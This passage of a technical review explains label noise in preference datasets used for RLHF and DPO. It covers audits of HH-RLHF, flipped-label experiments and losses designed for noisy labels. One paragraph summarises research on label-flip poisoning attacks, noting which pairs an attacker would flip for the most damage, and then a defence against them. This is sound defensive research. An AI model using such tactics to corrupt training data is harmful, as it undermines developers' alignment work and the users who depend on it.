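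Yeh and colleagues then looked for causes of unreliability in three sets of doubtful pairs: pairs whose label was opposed by both the whole committee and most annotators, pairs in which most annotators called both responses bad, and pairs from groups in which annotators often disagreed. They found six causes. The percentages below are shares of each set.

| Source | Example | Committee and annotators oppose label | Both responses bad | Annotators disagree |
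|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeling | Asked for date ideas other than board games, the chosen response offers board games; the rejected one suggests dancing and hiking | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Subjective question | For a trip to San Diego, one response suggests Legoland and the zoo, the other shopping and craft beer | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | Asked about laundry, one response asks follow-up questions and the other gives tips straight away | 6% | 25% | 29% |
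| Different thresholds | Asked for help with a fake online identity, one response explains how to change account details; some annotators find this harmless and others do not | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful advice in both | Both responses give workable ways to kill birds or cheat in exams | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | Both responses ignore the request and wander off into talk about TV shows | 9% | 36% | 4% |

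Swapping the chosen and rejected responses would correct only mislabeling, which accounts for 64% of the cases in the first set. That set comes from the 7.11% of pairs where no model agreed with the label, so clear mistakes in that group make up at most about 4.6% of HH-RLHF. This estimate rests on 40 pairs or fewer, and other groups contain some mistakes too. Much of the remaining doubt concerns pairs with no clearly better response, which developers can remove or keep. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods for cleaning datasets in these and other ways.

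The harmlessness part also shows that agreement statistics can mislead. The new annotators agreed more there than on the helpfulness part, apparently because they often judged both responses to be bad. Neither the original crowdworkers nor the reward models had that option, so for many of these pairs the original label and the models' votes were both close to arbitrary.

Five of the committee's eight models had been trained on data that included HH-RLHF, the dataset they were judging, which probably made them more likely to agree with its labels, including wrong ones. Models trained on overlapping data also tend to make the same mistakes, so the eight votes are weaker evidence than eight independent votes would be.

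### An ensemble trained on the dataset itself

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used no outside models at all. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different random order, and averaged the ten reward margins for every pair:

$$\hat\mu_i=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[r_m(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_m(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]$$

The average was below zero for about 25% of the pairs, so the models as a group scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one, even though they had been trained to do the opposite. This can happen because a reward model uses the same parameters for every pair. When a label conflicts with the pattern in many similar pairs, the model usually follows the pattern, at least until it has trained for long enough to memorize the exceptions.

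The average margin was −5.86 for a question about how to study efficiently, where annotators had rejected a paragraph of sensible advice. It was 0.0027 for a request for a running routine, where both responses asked what kind of running or program the user wanted. It was 9.16 for a pair in which the chosen response refused to give a singer's home address and the rejected one gave it.

To check the method, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a validation set, sorted the pairs by average margin and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the original labels in the group with the lowest margins, 54.4% in the group near zero and 95.6% in the group with the highest. GPT-4 would therefore usually reverse a label with a very negative margin. But a margin just below zero is almost no evidence of which response is better, so the 25% of pairs with negative margins is not an estimate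 of the share of wrong labels.

They also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the dataset. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest margins did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. The method selects these pairs because they contradict the rest of the dataset, so a model trained on them alone would be expected to contradict it too, which makes this result weaker evidence than it might seem.

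An ensemble of this kind measures whether a label is consistent with the other labels, not whether it is right. If nine in ten crowdworkers preferred long answers and the rest preferred short ones, the minority's labels would tend to get negative margins. Labels that reflected an error most annotators shared would get positive margins. The committee used by Yeh and colleagues disagreed with nearly the same share of HH-RLHF labels, but the two methods may have flagged different pairs.

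### Error or difference of taste

Much of the work on noisy labels treats disagreement as error. Xu, Ye and colleagues, in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that some recorded labels are reversed, and modify DPO to allow for a risk of flipping that varies from pair to pair. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* proposes a loss designed so that even severe label noise does not change the trained model. That model can then be used to estimate what the clean data look like.

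Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement between annotators is not noise. They collected the pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators preferred opposite responses, excluding pairs where no annotator had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They studied 100 such pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, assigning more than one cause to a pair where needed.

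| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
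| Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described its virtues as a server, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both interpretations are reasonable. Another prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators also disagreed about whether 53 or 356 words was the right length for the answer.

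Three researchers produced these percentages by reading the responses and inferring why annotators disagreed. Their agreement with each other was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The two responses differ in length in most pairs, including those on which all annotators agree, so length may cause less of the disagreement than the table suggests.

In their audit of HH-RLHF, Yeh and colleagues found that where annotators disagreed with each other, 94% of the unreliability came from subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds, and only 2% from mislabeling. Disagreement among annotators is therefore poor evidence that a label is wrong. Mislabeling was common only where every model in the committee and most annotators opposed the label, so those labels are probably wrong.

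Reward margins are not a reliable substitute for counting how many annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small margins identify the pairs on which opinion is strongly divided. They used AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly drawn divided pair has a smaller margin than a randomly drawn pair on which annotators agree, with 0.5 being chance. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether trained on majority labels or on every individual label. Reward models trained to predict a range of opinions did better. One version, which gives each response an average reward and a variance and trains on the full spread of annotators' answers, scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. These scores are still far from reliable detection, though the model predicted individual preferences as accurately as the ordinary models did.

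Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose keeping annotators' disagreement in the trained system. They train several reward models, weighted so that if 70% of annotators prefer response A, models with 70% of the total weight score A higher. This requires several labels per pair. Without records of who gave each label, nobody can recover the groups of annotators with similar opinions from the percentages alone. For example, if 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer C to D, the share who prefer both A and C could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

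A less drastic option is to keep one model but account for how much annotators agreed. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues object that DPO usually treats a disputed pair the same as a unanimous one, and they use reliability to guide training.

Showing annotators the same pair twice would help separate carelessness from differences in taste, since careless choices should change more often than considered ones. Most public datasets contain no such repeats.

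### Estimating the reliability of each user

Repeat labels are impossible when the annotators are ordinary chatbot users, who occasionally see two responses to their own question and click on one. These users know best what they wanted, but some click at random. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose estimating how careful each user is by drawing the two responses from models of unequal strength. A user who clicks at random will choose the stronger model's response half the time, and a careful user should choose it more often.

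They give every user $j$ an attentiveness $\eta_j$ between 0 and 1. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's response with probability $\mu$, user $j$ will choose it with probability

$$\tfrac12+\eta_j\big(\mu-\tfrac12\big)$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.74, meaning that a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model 74% of the time. A user who does so 62% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5. With only 50 choices, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.29, too large to judge one person's attentiveness reliably. Cai and Li therefore estimate each user's attentiveness together with its distribution across all users, using expectation-maximization. This algorithm estimates each user's probable attentiveness under the current guess about the whole population, uses the results to update that guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much.

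The choices alone cannot determine both $\mu$ and $\eta_j$. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu$ at 0.6, or barely attentive ($\eta_j=0.2$) with $\mu$ at 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate $\mu$. Their main analysis assumes that $\mu$ is the same for all users.

The method was tested on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model supplied the attentive choices, and coin tosses supplied the rest. A 7-billion-parameter model was then trained with DPO, either on all the labels or on only those from the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness. When the gap between the two models that produced the responses was very large ($\mu=0.98$), filtering raised the win rate over the untrained model from 58% to 64%. With $\mu=0.74$, it rose from 60% to 64%. When both responses came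 from the same model, filtering made no difference, as the formula predicts. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have given 67% in all three cases.

This test involved no real people, whose differing tastes would again be a problem. A careful user might often prefer the weaker model because they like short answers or ask only easy questions that both models answer well, and the formula would count that as inattention. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when $\mu$ varies, but this would not help when two people ask the same questions and want different answers.

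### Auditing without a ground truth

All these audits compare labels with other opinions, whether from people or from models, because for most pairs there is no independent record of the right answer. The number of disputed labels therefore depends on the auditing model's mistakes as well as the annotators'. Suppose each pair does have a right answer, a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and the auditing model is wrong on a share $a$ of pairs, independently of the labels. It will then dispute a share

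$$d=e(1-a)+(1-e)a$$

If a judge model disputes 25% of labels and is wrong 5% of the time, about 22% of the labels are wrong. If the judge is wrong 15% of the time, 14% of the labels are wrong, and if it is wrong 25% of the time, every label could be right. Error rates of this size are plausible. The judge model in *SHARD* agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on which response was more helpful in only 76% of cases, though some of the disagreement arose because ties were allowed.

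Language models can still be better than individual people at predicting the average opinion. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well assistants support their users' control over decisions, had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 responses. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with their average rating at an alpha of 0.583, while single crowdworkers agreed with the average of the others at 0.320. Such a model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a panel of annotators, although the panel's average rating can itself be wrong.

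Models used to audit labels also have biases. In MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues examined pairs in which one response complied with a questionable request, the other refused, and annotators disagreed about which was better. The judge model favored the complying response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. An audit using this judge would flag most labels favoring refusal as doubtful, even though the annotators were divided.

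Errors that people and models share are even harder to find, because both agree with the wrong label. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* reports that preference judgments give too little weight to factual accuracy. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check many facts, and noticed that the workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A reward model trained on such choices may learn to score responses with these links higher, and its scores would then agree with the labels. Opening the links is a better test for this kind of error than collecting more votes.

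## Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Auditors have to estimate how many labels are wrong without knowing the right answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding errors themselves. They swap the chosen and rejected responses in a known share of the pairs, train a model on the altered dataset, and measure how much worse it becomes. Some also use the result to score the dataset, because they expect good data to tolerate more flips.

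### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B with probability $P$, and someone then flips each label with probability $e$, whatever the pair contains. A label in favor of A can now arise in two ways. Either the annotator preferred A and the label stayed as it was, or the annotator preferred B and a flip reversed the label. The probability of a label in favor of A is therefore

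$$P'=(1-e)P+e(1-P)=e+(1-2e)P$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$P'-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\big(P-\tfrac12\big)$$

If the flip rate $e$ is below one half, the response that most annotators prefer still gets most of the labels, but by a smaller majority. With $P=0.8$ and $e=0.3$, the probability after flipping, $P'$, is 0.62. The log-odds, and with them the reward margin, fall from 1.39 to 0.49. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that the best policy under the DPO loss reproduces $P'$ rather than $P$.

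Flips compress large margins the most. Since $P'$ cannot exceed $1-e$, no margin can be larger than 0.85 when 30% of labels are flipped. A pair with $P=0.99$ starts with a margin of 4.60, more than three times that of a pair with $P=0.8$. After the flips, its margin is 0.83, less than twice as large as the other pair's. A reward model trained on enough of these labels would still rank both pairs correctly, but its margins would show less clearly which pair has the larger difference.

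How many labels are enough depends steeply on the flip rate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that a version of DPO corrected for flips needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels. By that rule, 100,000 pairs are worth the following:

| Share of labels flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent number of clean pairs | 64,000 | 36,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

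The rule comes from upper bounds on the error of a simplified kind of policy, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Shen and colleagues were the first to propose scoring whole preference datasets, and one of their three measures was tolerance of flipped labels. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and LMSYS, a collection of human votes between chatbots. The table shows how much of its best accuracy on held-out pairs each reward model kept when they flipped 30% of the training labels.

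| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that all four datasets are extremely tolerant of noise. Accuracy held up until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped, and they saw the same pattern on RewardBench.

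These percentages make the damage look smaller than it is, because guessing alone gives 50% accuracy. Suppose a reward model reaches 70% with the original labels. Guessing would then keep 71% of that accuracy. Keeping 78.9%, as Llama 2 did on HH-RLHF, would mean an accuracy of 55% and a loss of about three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. Keeping 95% would mean an accuracy of 66.5% and a loss of about a sixth of that advantage. The measure also makes poor datasets look better than they are. If no model can get above 60%, guessing keeps 83% of the best accuracy.

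The reward models' confidence changed much more visibly than their accuracy. As the flip rate rose, the predicted probability that the chosen response would win moved towards 0.5, as the formula implies. It moved faster for HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the other two datasets, which Shen and colleagues take as a hint that the labels in HH-RLHF were noisier to begin with.

They also measured calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Their method puts predictions of similar size into groups $B_m$ and computes the expected calibration error:

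$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the average predicted probability that the first response is better, and $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of cases in which it is better. Each pair enters twice, once in each order, because otherwise the first response would always be the winner. For reward models trained on UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of labels lowered the error from 0.183 to 0.086 by making overconfident models less confident. The lower error is not evidence of better data, since a model that predicts 0.5 for every pair has an error of zero.

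Shen and colleagues' second measure is the gain from adding more pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF gained the most, with 2.4 to 4.7% more held-out accuracy for each doubling of the training data. Models needed at least half of that dataset to reach 95% of their final accuracy, but only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF, depending on the model. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes made results worse. The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every size, HH-RLHF for reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues suggest that anyone who releases a dataset should report how much better the full dataset performs than a tenth or a quarter of it.

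Shen and colleagues' third measure is the similarity of the two responses in a pair. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. HH-RLHF had many more pairs with similar responses than UltraFeedback. They expected pairs with a similarity below 0.8 to be more informative, and compared training on them with training on an equally large random sample. The dissimilar pairs often helped the model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

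### Policies trained on flipped labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the trained policy instead. They needed labels that were correct by definition, so they trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. A language model with 770 million parameters wrote eight responses to each prompt, and they grouped these into four pairs. They labeled the pairs with the reward model, flipped between 5% and 50% of the labels, and trained the language model on them with DPO. Its win rate was the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored its response above one it wrote before the training.

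These experiments use three kinds of noise to make labels wrong. Random noise flips each label with the same probability. Stochastic noise samples each label using the probability from the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in reward divided by a temperature, so most wrong labels fall on pairs with similar rewards. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's reward before comparing the two responses, which imitates an inaccurate reward model.

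On both tasks (summaries of Reddit posts and the helpfulness prompts of HH-RLHF), the damage grew faster as the noise increased. Below 30% noise, another ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%. The type of noise made no significant difference. Xu et al. and Liang et al. both cite the 30-point loss without mentioning that it occurs only at very high noise rates.

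This result is closer to Shen and colleagues' than the two conclusions suggest. In both studies the damage is moderate up to about 30% flips and severe beyond 40%. The rule for equivalent clean pairs follows a similar pattern. Raising the flip rate from 20% to 30% reduces the number of equivalent clean pairs from 36,000 to 16,000, and raising it from 40% to 50% reduces the remaining 4,000 to zero.

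Gao and colleagues count every choice of the lower-scoring response as noise. At a temperature of 1, their stochastic method is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. Judging by the temperatures they needed for each noise rate, annotators who followed that model perfectly would give "wrong" labels about 21% of the time on the summaries and 29% on the helpfulness prompts. DPO is designed for this kind of randomness and infers the margins from it. A noise rate of 20% in this experiment is therefore milder than flipping 20% of the labels in a dataset of real human choices.

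Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Stronger regularization, through a higher $\beta$ or more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), did not help and sometimes made things worse. Filtering worked better. They kept only pairs whose two rewards differed enough to imply a confident preference. A threshold of 80% confidence removed more than half of the data but improved the win rate under stochastic and Gaussian noise. Filtering did not help with random noise, which flips the labels of clear pairs as often as close ones. The filter also used the same reward model that defined the correct labels, and developers don't have such a model in practice.

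### Why accuracy can hold while the policy gets worse

Accuracy counts a pair as correct however small its margin is, but the size of the margin determines how far the policy moves. The optimal policy under DPO's objective multiplies the reference model's odds of response A over response B by $\exp(\text{margin}/\beta)$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and 80% of annotators preferring A, the margin is 1.39 and the factor is about a million. Flipping 30% of the labels lowers the margin to 0.49 and the factor to about 130. A reward model would rank this pair correctly in both cases, but the policy trained on the flipped labels stays much closer to the reference model and keeps more of its flaws.

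In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) flipped preference labels used to train a model to write positive film reviews. With 10% and 30% of labels flipped, the policy moved away from the reference model more slowly and its reward rose more slowly. In theory, a lower $\beta$ could make up for smaller margins, but when they lowered it with 40% of labels flipped, the policy still fell short of one trained on clean labels. A lower $\beta$ also amplifies the effect of random errors in the margins, and it cannot undo the uneven compression of large and small margins.

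The damage from wrong labels may build up over repeated rounds of training. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters for three rounds. In each round, they labeled the model's new responses with a reward model and flipped 10% of the labels. The policy from each round served as the reference model for the next. Performance peaked in the second round and fell in the third. Fu and Xue attribute the drop to accumulated noise, but repeated DPO can also overshoot when the labels are correct.

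### Flips that depend on the pair

Real errors are rarely spread randomly across pairs. The derivation above still applies if each pair has its own flip probability $e(x)$, but the order is preserved only for pairs where $e(x)$ is below one half. Careless mistakes on close pairs usually meet this condition, but a systematic bias may not. If annotators nearly always reject the better response when it is very long, most labels for such pairs are wrong, and collecting more of them strengthens the model's preference for the worse response.

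Xu and colleagues created errors of this kind. They computed each pair's flip probability from features such as response length, and flipped the pairs where it exceeded 0.8. The flipped pairs therefore resembled one another, unlike those in a random sample. One of their datasets was HH Golden, where the chosen and rejected responses come from clearly different sources and are very easy to tell apart. The table shows the results of ordinary DPO with a 1-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs with a positive implicit reward margin, and the win rate is against the model before DPO.

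| Share of labels flipped | HH Golden, accuracy | HH Golden, win rate | UltraFeedback, accuracy | UltraFeedback, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 64.4% |

On HH Golden, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by only five points but left the policy worse than before training. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% left accuracy close to chance, yet the policy still won 64% of comparisons. Accuracy on held-out pairs can therefore overstate or understate the policy's quality.

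Liang and colleagues point out that wrong labels on easy pairs produce large gradients in DPO too, which may partly explain the HH Golden result. Suppose the policy has learned an easy dataset well enough to give the better response a 95% chance of winning. A correct label then has a gradient weight of 0.05, and a wrong one has a weight of 0.95. If 10% of the labels are wrong, their total weight is about twice that of the 90% that are correct.

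The harm from a flip also depends on how different the two responses are. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies a simplified policy in which the log-odds of two responses depend linearly on the difference $v$ between their features. The correct label gives the gradient $-\beta(1-p)v$, where $p$ is the policy's current probability for the better response, and the flipped label gives $\beta pv$. A flip therefore changes the gradient by $\beta v$, whatever the policy has learned. To do the most damage with few flips, an attacker should look for pairs with a large $v$ in a direction that serves the attack.

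As a defense, Yang and colleagues remove the pairs with the largest differences before training, without trying to identify the wrong labels. This helps most when the flips are concentrated on those pairs. Otherwise, it throws away good data.

### Losses designed for noisy labels

A developer who suspects wrong labels can also change the loss. Write $\ell_+$ for the DPO loss of a pair as labeled, and $\ell_-$ for its loss with the label reversed. Two simple corrections for an assumed flip rate $e$ are conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO):

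$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=(1-e)\,\ell_++e\,\ell_-,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-e)\,\ell_+-e\,\ell_-}{1-2e}$$

cDPO mixes in some of the reversed loss, which keeps the policy from becoming too confident. It does not undo the effect of the flips. In the example with $P=0.8$ and $e=0.3$, the flipped labels favor response A 62% of the time, and cDPO shrinks this once more, to 55%.

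rDPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed, subtracts the reversed loss instead. For the egg pair with its margin of 1.5, $\ell_+$ is 0.20 and $\ell_-$ is 1.70 if the label is right. With $e=0.3$, the rDPO loss is −0.92 under the right label and 2.83 under the wrong one. Their average, weighted 70 to 30, is 0.20, exactly the loss that clean data would give. With unlimited data rDPO would therefore recover the original 80%.

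To be correct on average, rDPO raises the gradient weight of every pair by $e/(1-2e)$, or 0.75 in this example, so it also pushes harder in the wrong direction on each flipped pair. The weight never falls to zero, so a large network that memorizes its labels can keep increasing the margins, including those of wrong labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on film reviews, using 10,000 pairs, 40% of them flipped. A classifier scored how positive the generated reviews were, with 1 as the ideal. After 1,000 training steps, rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data, while DPO on the flipped data scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. The flips were random, and the researchers gave rDPO the flip rate, which a developer has to estimate or tune in practice.

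Other methods do not need a flip rate. The Dr. DPO loss of Wu and colleagues gives less weight to pairs whose labels are improbable under the policy, and ROPO does something similar and also removes the pairs with the highest loss. Xu and colleagues' flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) trains a small model to predict each pair's flip probability from the responses' lengths, probabilities under the policy and implicit rewards. It alternates between updating this model and the policy. When the estimated flip probability exceeds one half, FA-DPO trains the policy towards the reversed label.

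Xu and colleagues compared these losses on their pair-dependent flips. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training, with 40% of labels flipped.

| Method | Pythia 1B, HH Golden | Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.9% | 64.4% | 56.1% | 35.4% |
| cDPO | 49.1% | 67.1% | 56.1% | 34.6% |
| rDPO | 54.1% | 57.8% | 55.9% | 36.7% |
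| ROPO | 49.2% | 67.3% | 50.3% | 36.4% |
| FA-DPO | 78.6% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 59.0% |

For the two larger models, none of the three older methods was clearly better than ordinary DPO. FA-DPO was much better, but the test suited it because the flips came from the same type of model that FA-DPO uses to predict them. With only the errors already in the data, FA-DPO's win rate was 66.9% on UltraFeedback, compared with 67.0% for DPO, and 88.7% on HH Golden, compared with 87.0% for DPO.

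A loss that helps with one kind of label noise can do harm with another. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips in HH-RLHF with flips that favor shorter responses. Once at least 20% of labels were flipped to favor shorter responses, Dr. DPO had lower accuracy than ordinary DPO. A policy that has already learned to prefer short responses assigns high probability to the flipped labels, so Dr. DPO gives too little weight to the correct ones.

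In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) use the policy's implicit reward margins to decide how to treat each label. A large positive margin counts as evidence that the label is right, a large negative one as evidence that it is reversed, and a margin near the average as evidence of a tie. They compared their method and five others with ordinary DPO, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. On UltraFeedback without added flips, PLC-DPO averaged 60.7% and ROPO 59.6%, while the others stayed at or below 50.2%. Across a wider set of tests on four datasets, PLC-DPO still averaged 60.5%, but ROPO fell to 46.7%, with a worst result of 12.7%.

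Cho and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels at random and used PLC-DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the resulting data. The model still won 61.9% of comparisons with a DPO model trained on the unflipped data, though the test used only 80 prompts, so the standard error is five or six points. The result also suggests that PLC-DPO does something besides correcting flips, since undoing them perfectly would only restore the original dataset.

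Some robust losses may help mainly by making the policy less confident. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) reports that rDPO trained with about 27% of labels deliberately flipped did better than DPO, and suggests that the added noise may reduce overfitting. An improvement from switching to a robust loss therefore doesn't show that the dataset had many wrong labels.

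### Tolerance of flips as a quality score

Shen and colleagues infer that better preference datasets can tolerate more label noise. The evidence for this is weak, because a dataset's tolerance depends on at least two largely unrelated things: how many of its labels were wrong at the start and how redundant its examples are.

Existing errors and added flips combine by multiplication. If a share $e_0$ of labels is already wrong at random and someone flips a further share $e_1$, the total error rate $e$ satisfies

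$$1-2e=(1-2e_0)(1-2e_1)$$

If 20% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random raises the error rate to 38%. By the rule of Chowdhury and colleagues, 100,000 such pairs are equivalent to 36,000 clean pairs before the flips and about 5,800 after. A perfectly labeled dataset of the same size falls from 100,000 to 16,000. If the task takes 10,000 clean pairs to learn, only the perfectly labeled dataset is still sufficient after the flips. In this situation, tolerance to flips does indicate cleaner labels. But a dataset so noisy that reward models trained on it barely beat guessing would also look tolerant, because their accuracy has little room to fall.

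Redundant pairs make a dataset more tolerant of flipped labels, but not more useful. If eleven pairs all show that a hard yolk takes about ten minutes and each label has a 30% chance of being flipped, most of the eleven labels will still be right 92% of the time. The label on a single pair about a rare topic will be right only 70% of the time. The most tolerant dataset would repeat one simple rule, such as preferring the longer response, in every pair.

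The results of Shen and colleagues show both effects. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 84.9% of its accuracy with PKU-SafeRLHF and 93.3% with UltraFeedback. But additional data also helped most with PKU-SafeRLHF, so its lower tolerance of flipped labels may mean that its pairs repeat each other less. Tolerance was lowest with HH-RLHF, although the model learned nearly everything from a small part of it, which points to noisy labels. Tolerance alone therefore cannot distinguish noisy labels from low redundancy. It also depends on the base model. With HH-RLHF, Llama 2 kept 78.9% of its accuracy, while Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained on part of that dataset, kept 92.7%.

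Planted flips are more useful for testing methods meant to find wrong labels, because researchers know which labels they changed. Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, and their method's estimates identified the flipped pairs with an AUROC of 0.731. Flipped labels are hard to find when annotators are closely divided between two responses. If 60% of annotators prefer one response and 30% of labels are flipped, the best DPO policy gives that response a 54% chance of being preferred. Liang and colleagues show that a policy's predictions must then be within four percentage points of their ideal values to guarantee a lower loss for a right label than for a flipped one. Natural errors are probably even harder to find, since people tend to make them on such close pairs.

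## Experiments that vary the quality of the responses

Correct labels are not enough if the responses are poor. A developer with a limited budget can spend it on improving the chosen responses, selecting the rejected responses more carefully, or widening the quality gap between the two. To find out which matters most, researchers keep the prompts fixed and vary the responses.

### The best policy under the DPO loss

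Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, approached the question with both mathematics and experiments. They begin with the policy that would minimize the DPO loss. Let $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ be the share of chosen responses to prompt $x$ that are $y$, and let $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ be its share among the rejected responses. If the chosen and rejected responses in each pair are independent draws from these two distributions, the best policy is

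$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is the earlier formula for the best policy, with the logarithm of the ratio in place of the reward. A response gains probability if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, whether or not annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. The independence assumption suits datasets that always take the chosen response from one model and the rejected response from another. It is less accurate when a judge assigns the label by comparing the two responses.

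Suppose a model can give only three answers to the egg question:

| | Excellent | Fair | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Chosen responses | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Rejected responses | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Ratio of chosen to rejected | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Best policy with β = 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Best policy with β = 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |

With $\beta=1$, the best policy has exactly the same distribution as the chosen responses, because the rejected responses have the same distribution as the reference model. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve. But they set $\beta$ to 0.1 in their experiments, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. In the example, only one in five chosen responses is excellent, yet the best policy gives the excellent answer 99.4% of the time. The formula allows a policy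 to be much better than the average chosen response, although real training usually stops long before this optimum.

The formula also gives the two distributions equal weight, so halving a response's share among the rejected responses has the same effect as doubling its share among the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues argue that rejected responses still matter less, because changing them has little effect when the change involves only responses that are rare among the chosen ones. For example, if no chosen response were bad, the best policy would avoid both bad answers and gibberish, however the rejected responses were divided between the two.

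In the table, however, a fifth of the chosen responses are bad. If a developer replaced all the bad rejected responses with gibberish, bad responses would appear only as chosen ones, and the best policy would produce only bad responses. Rejected responses are useful when they contain the same mistakes as some of the chosen ones.

### Good answers that are missing from the dataset

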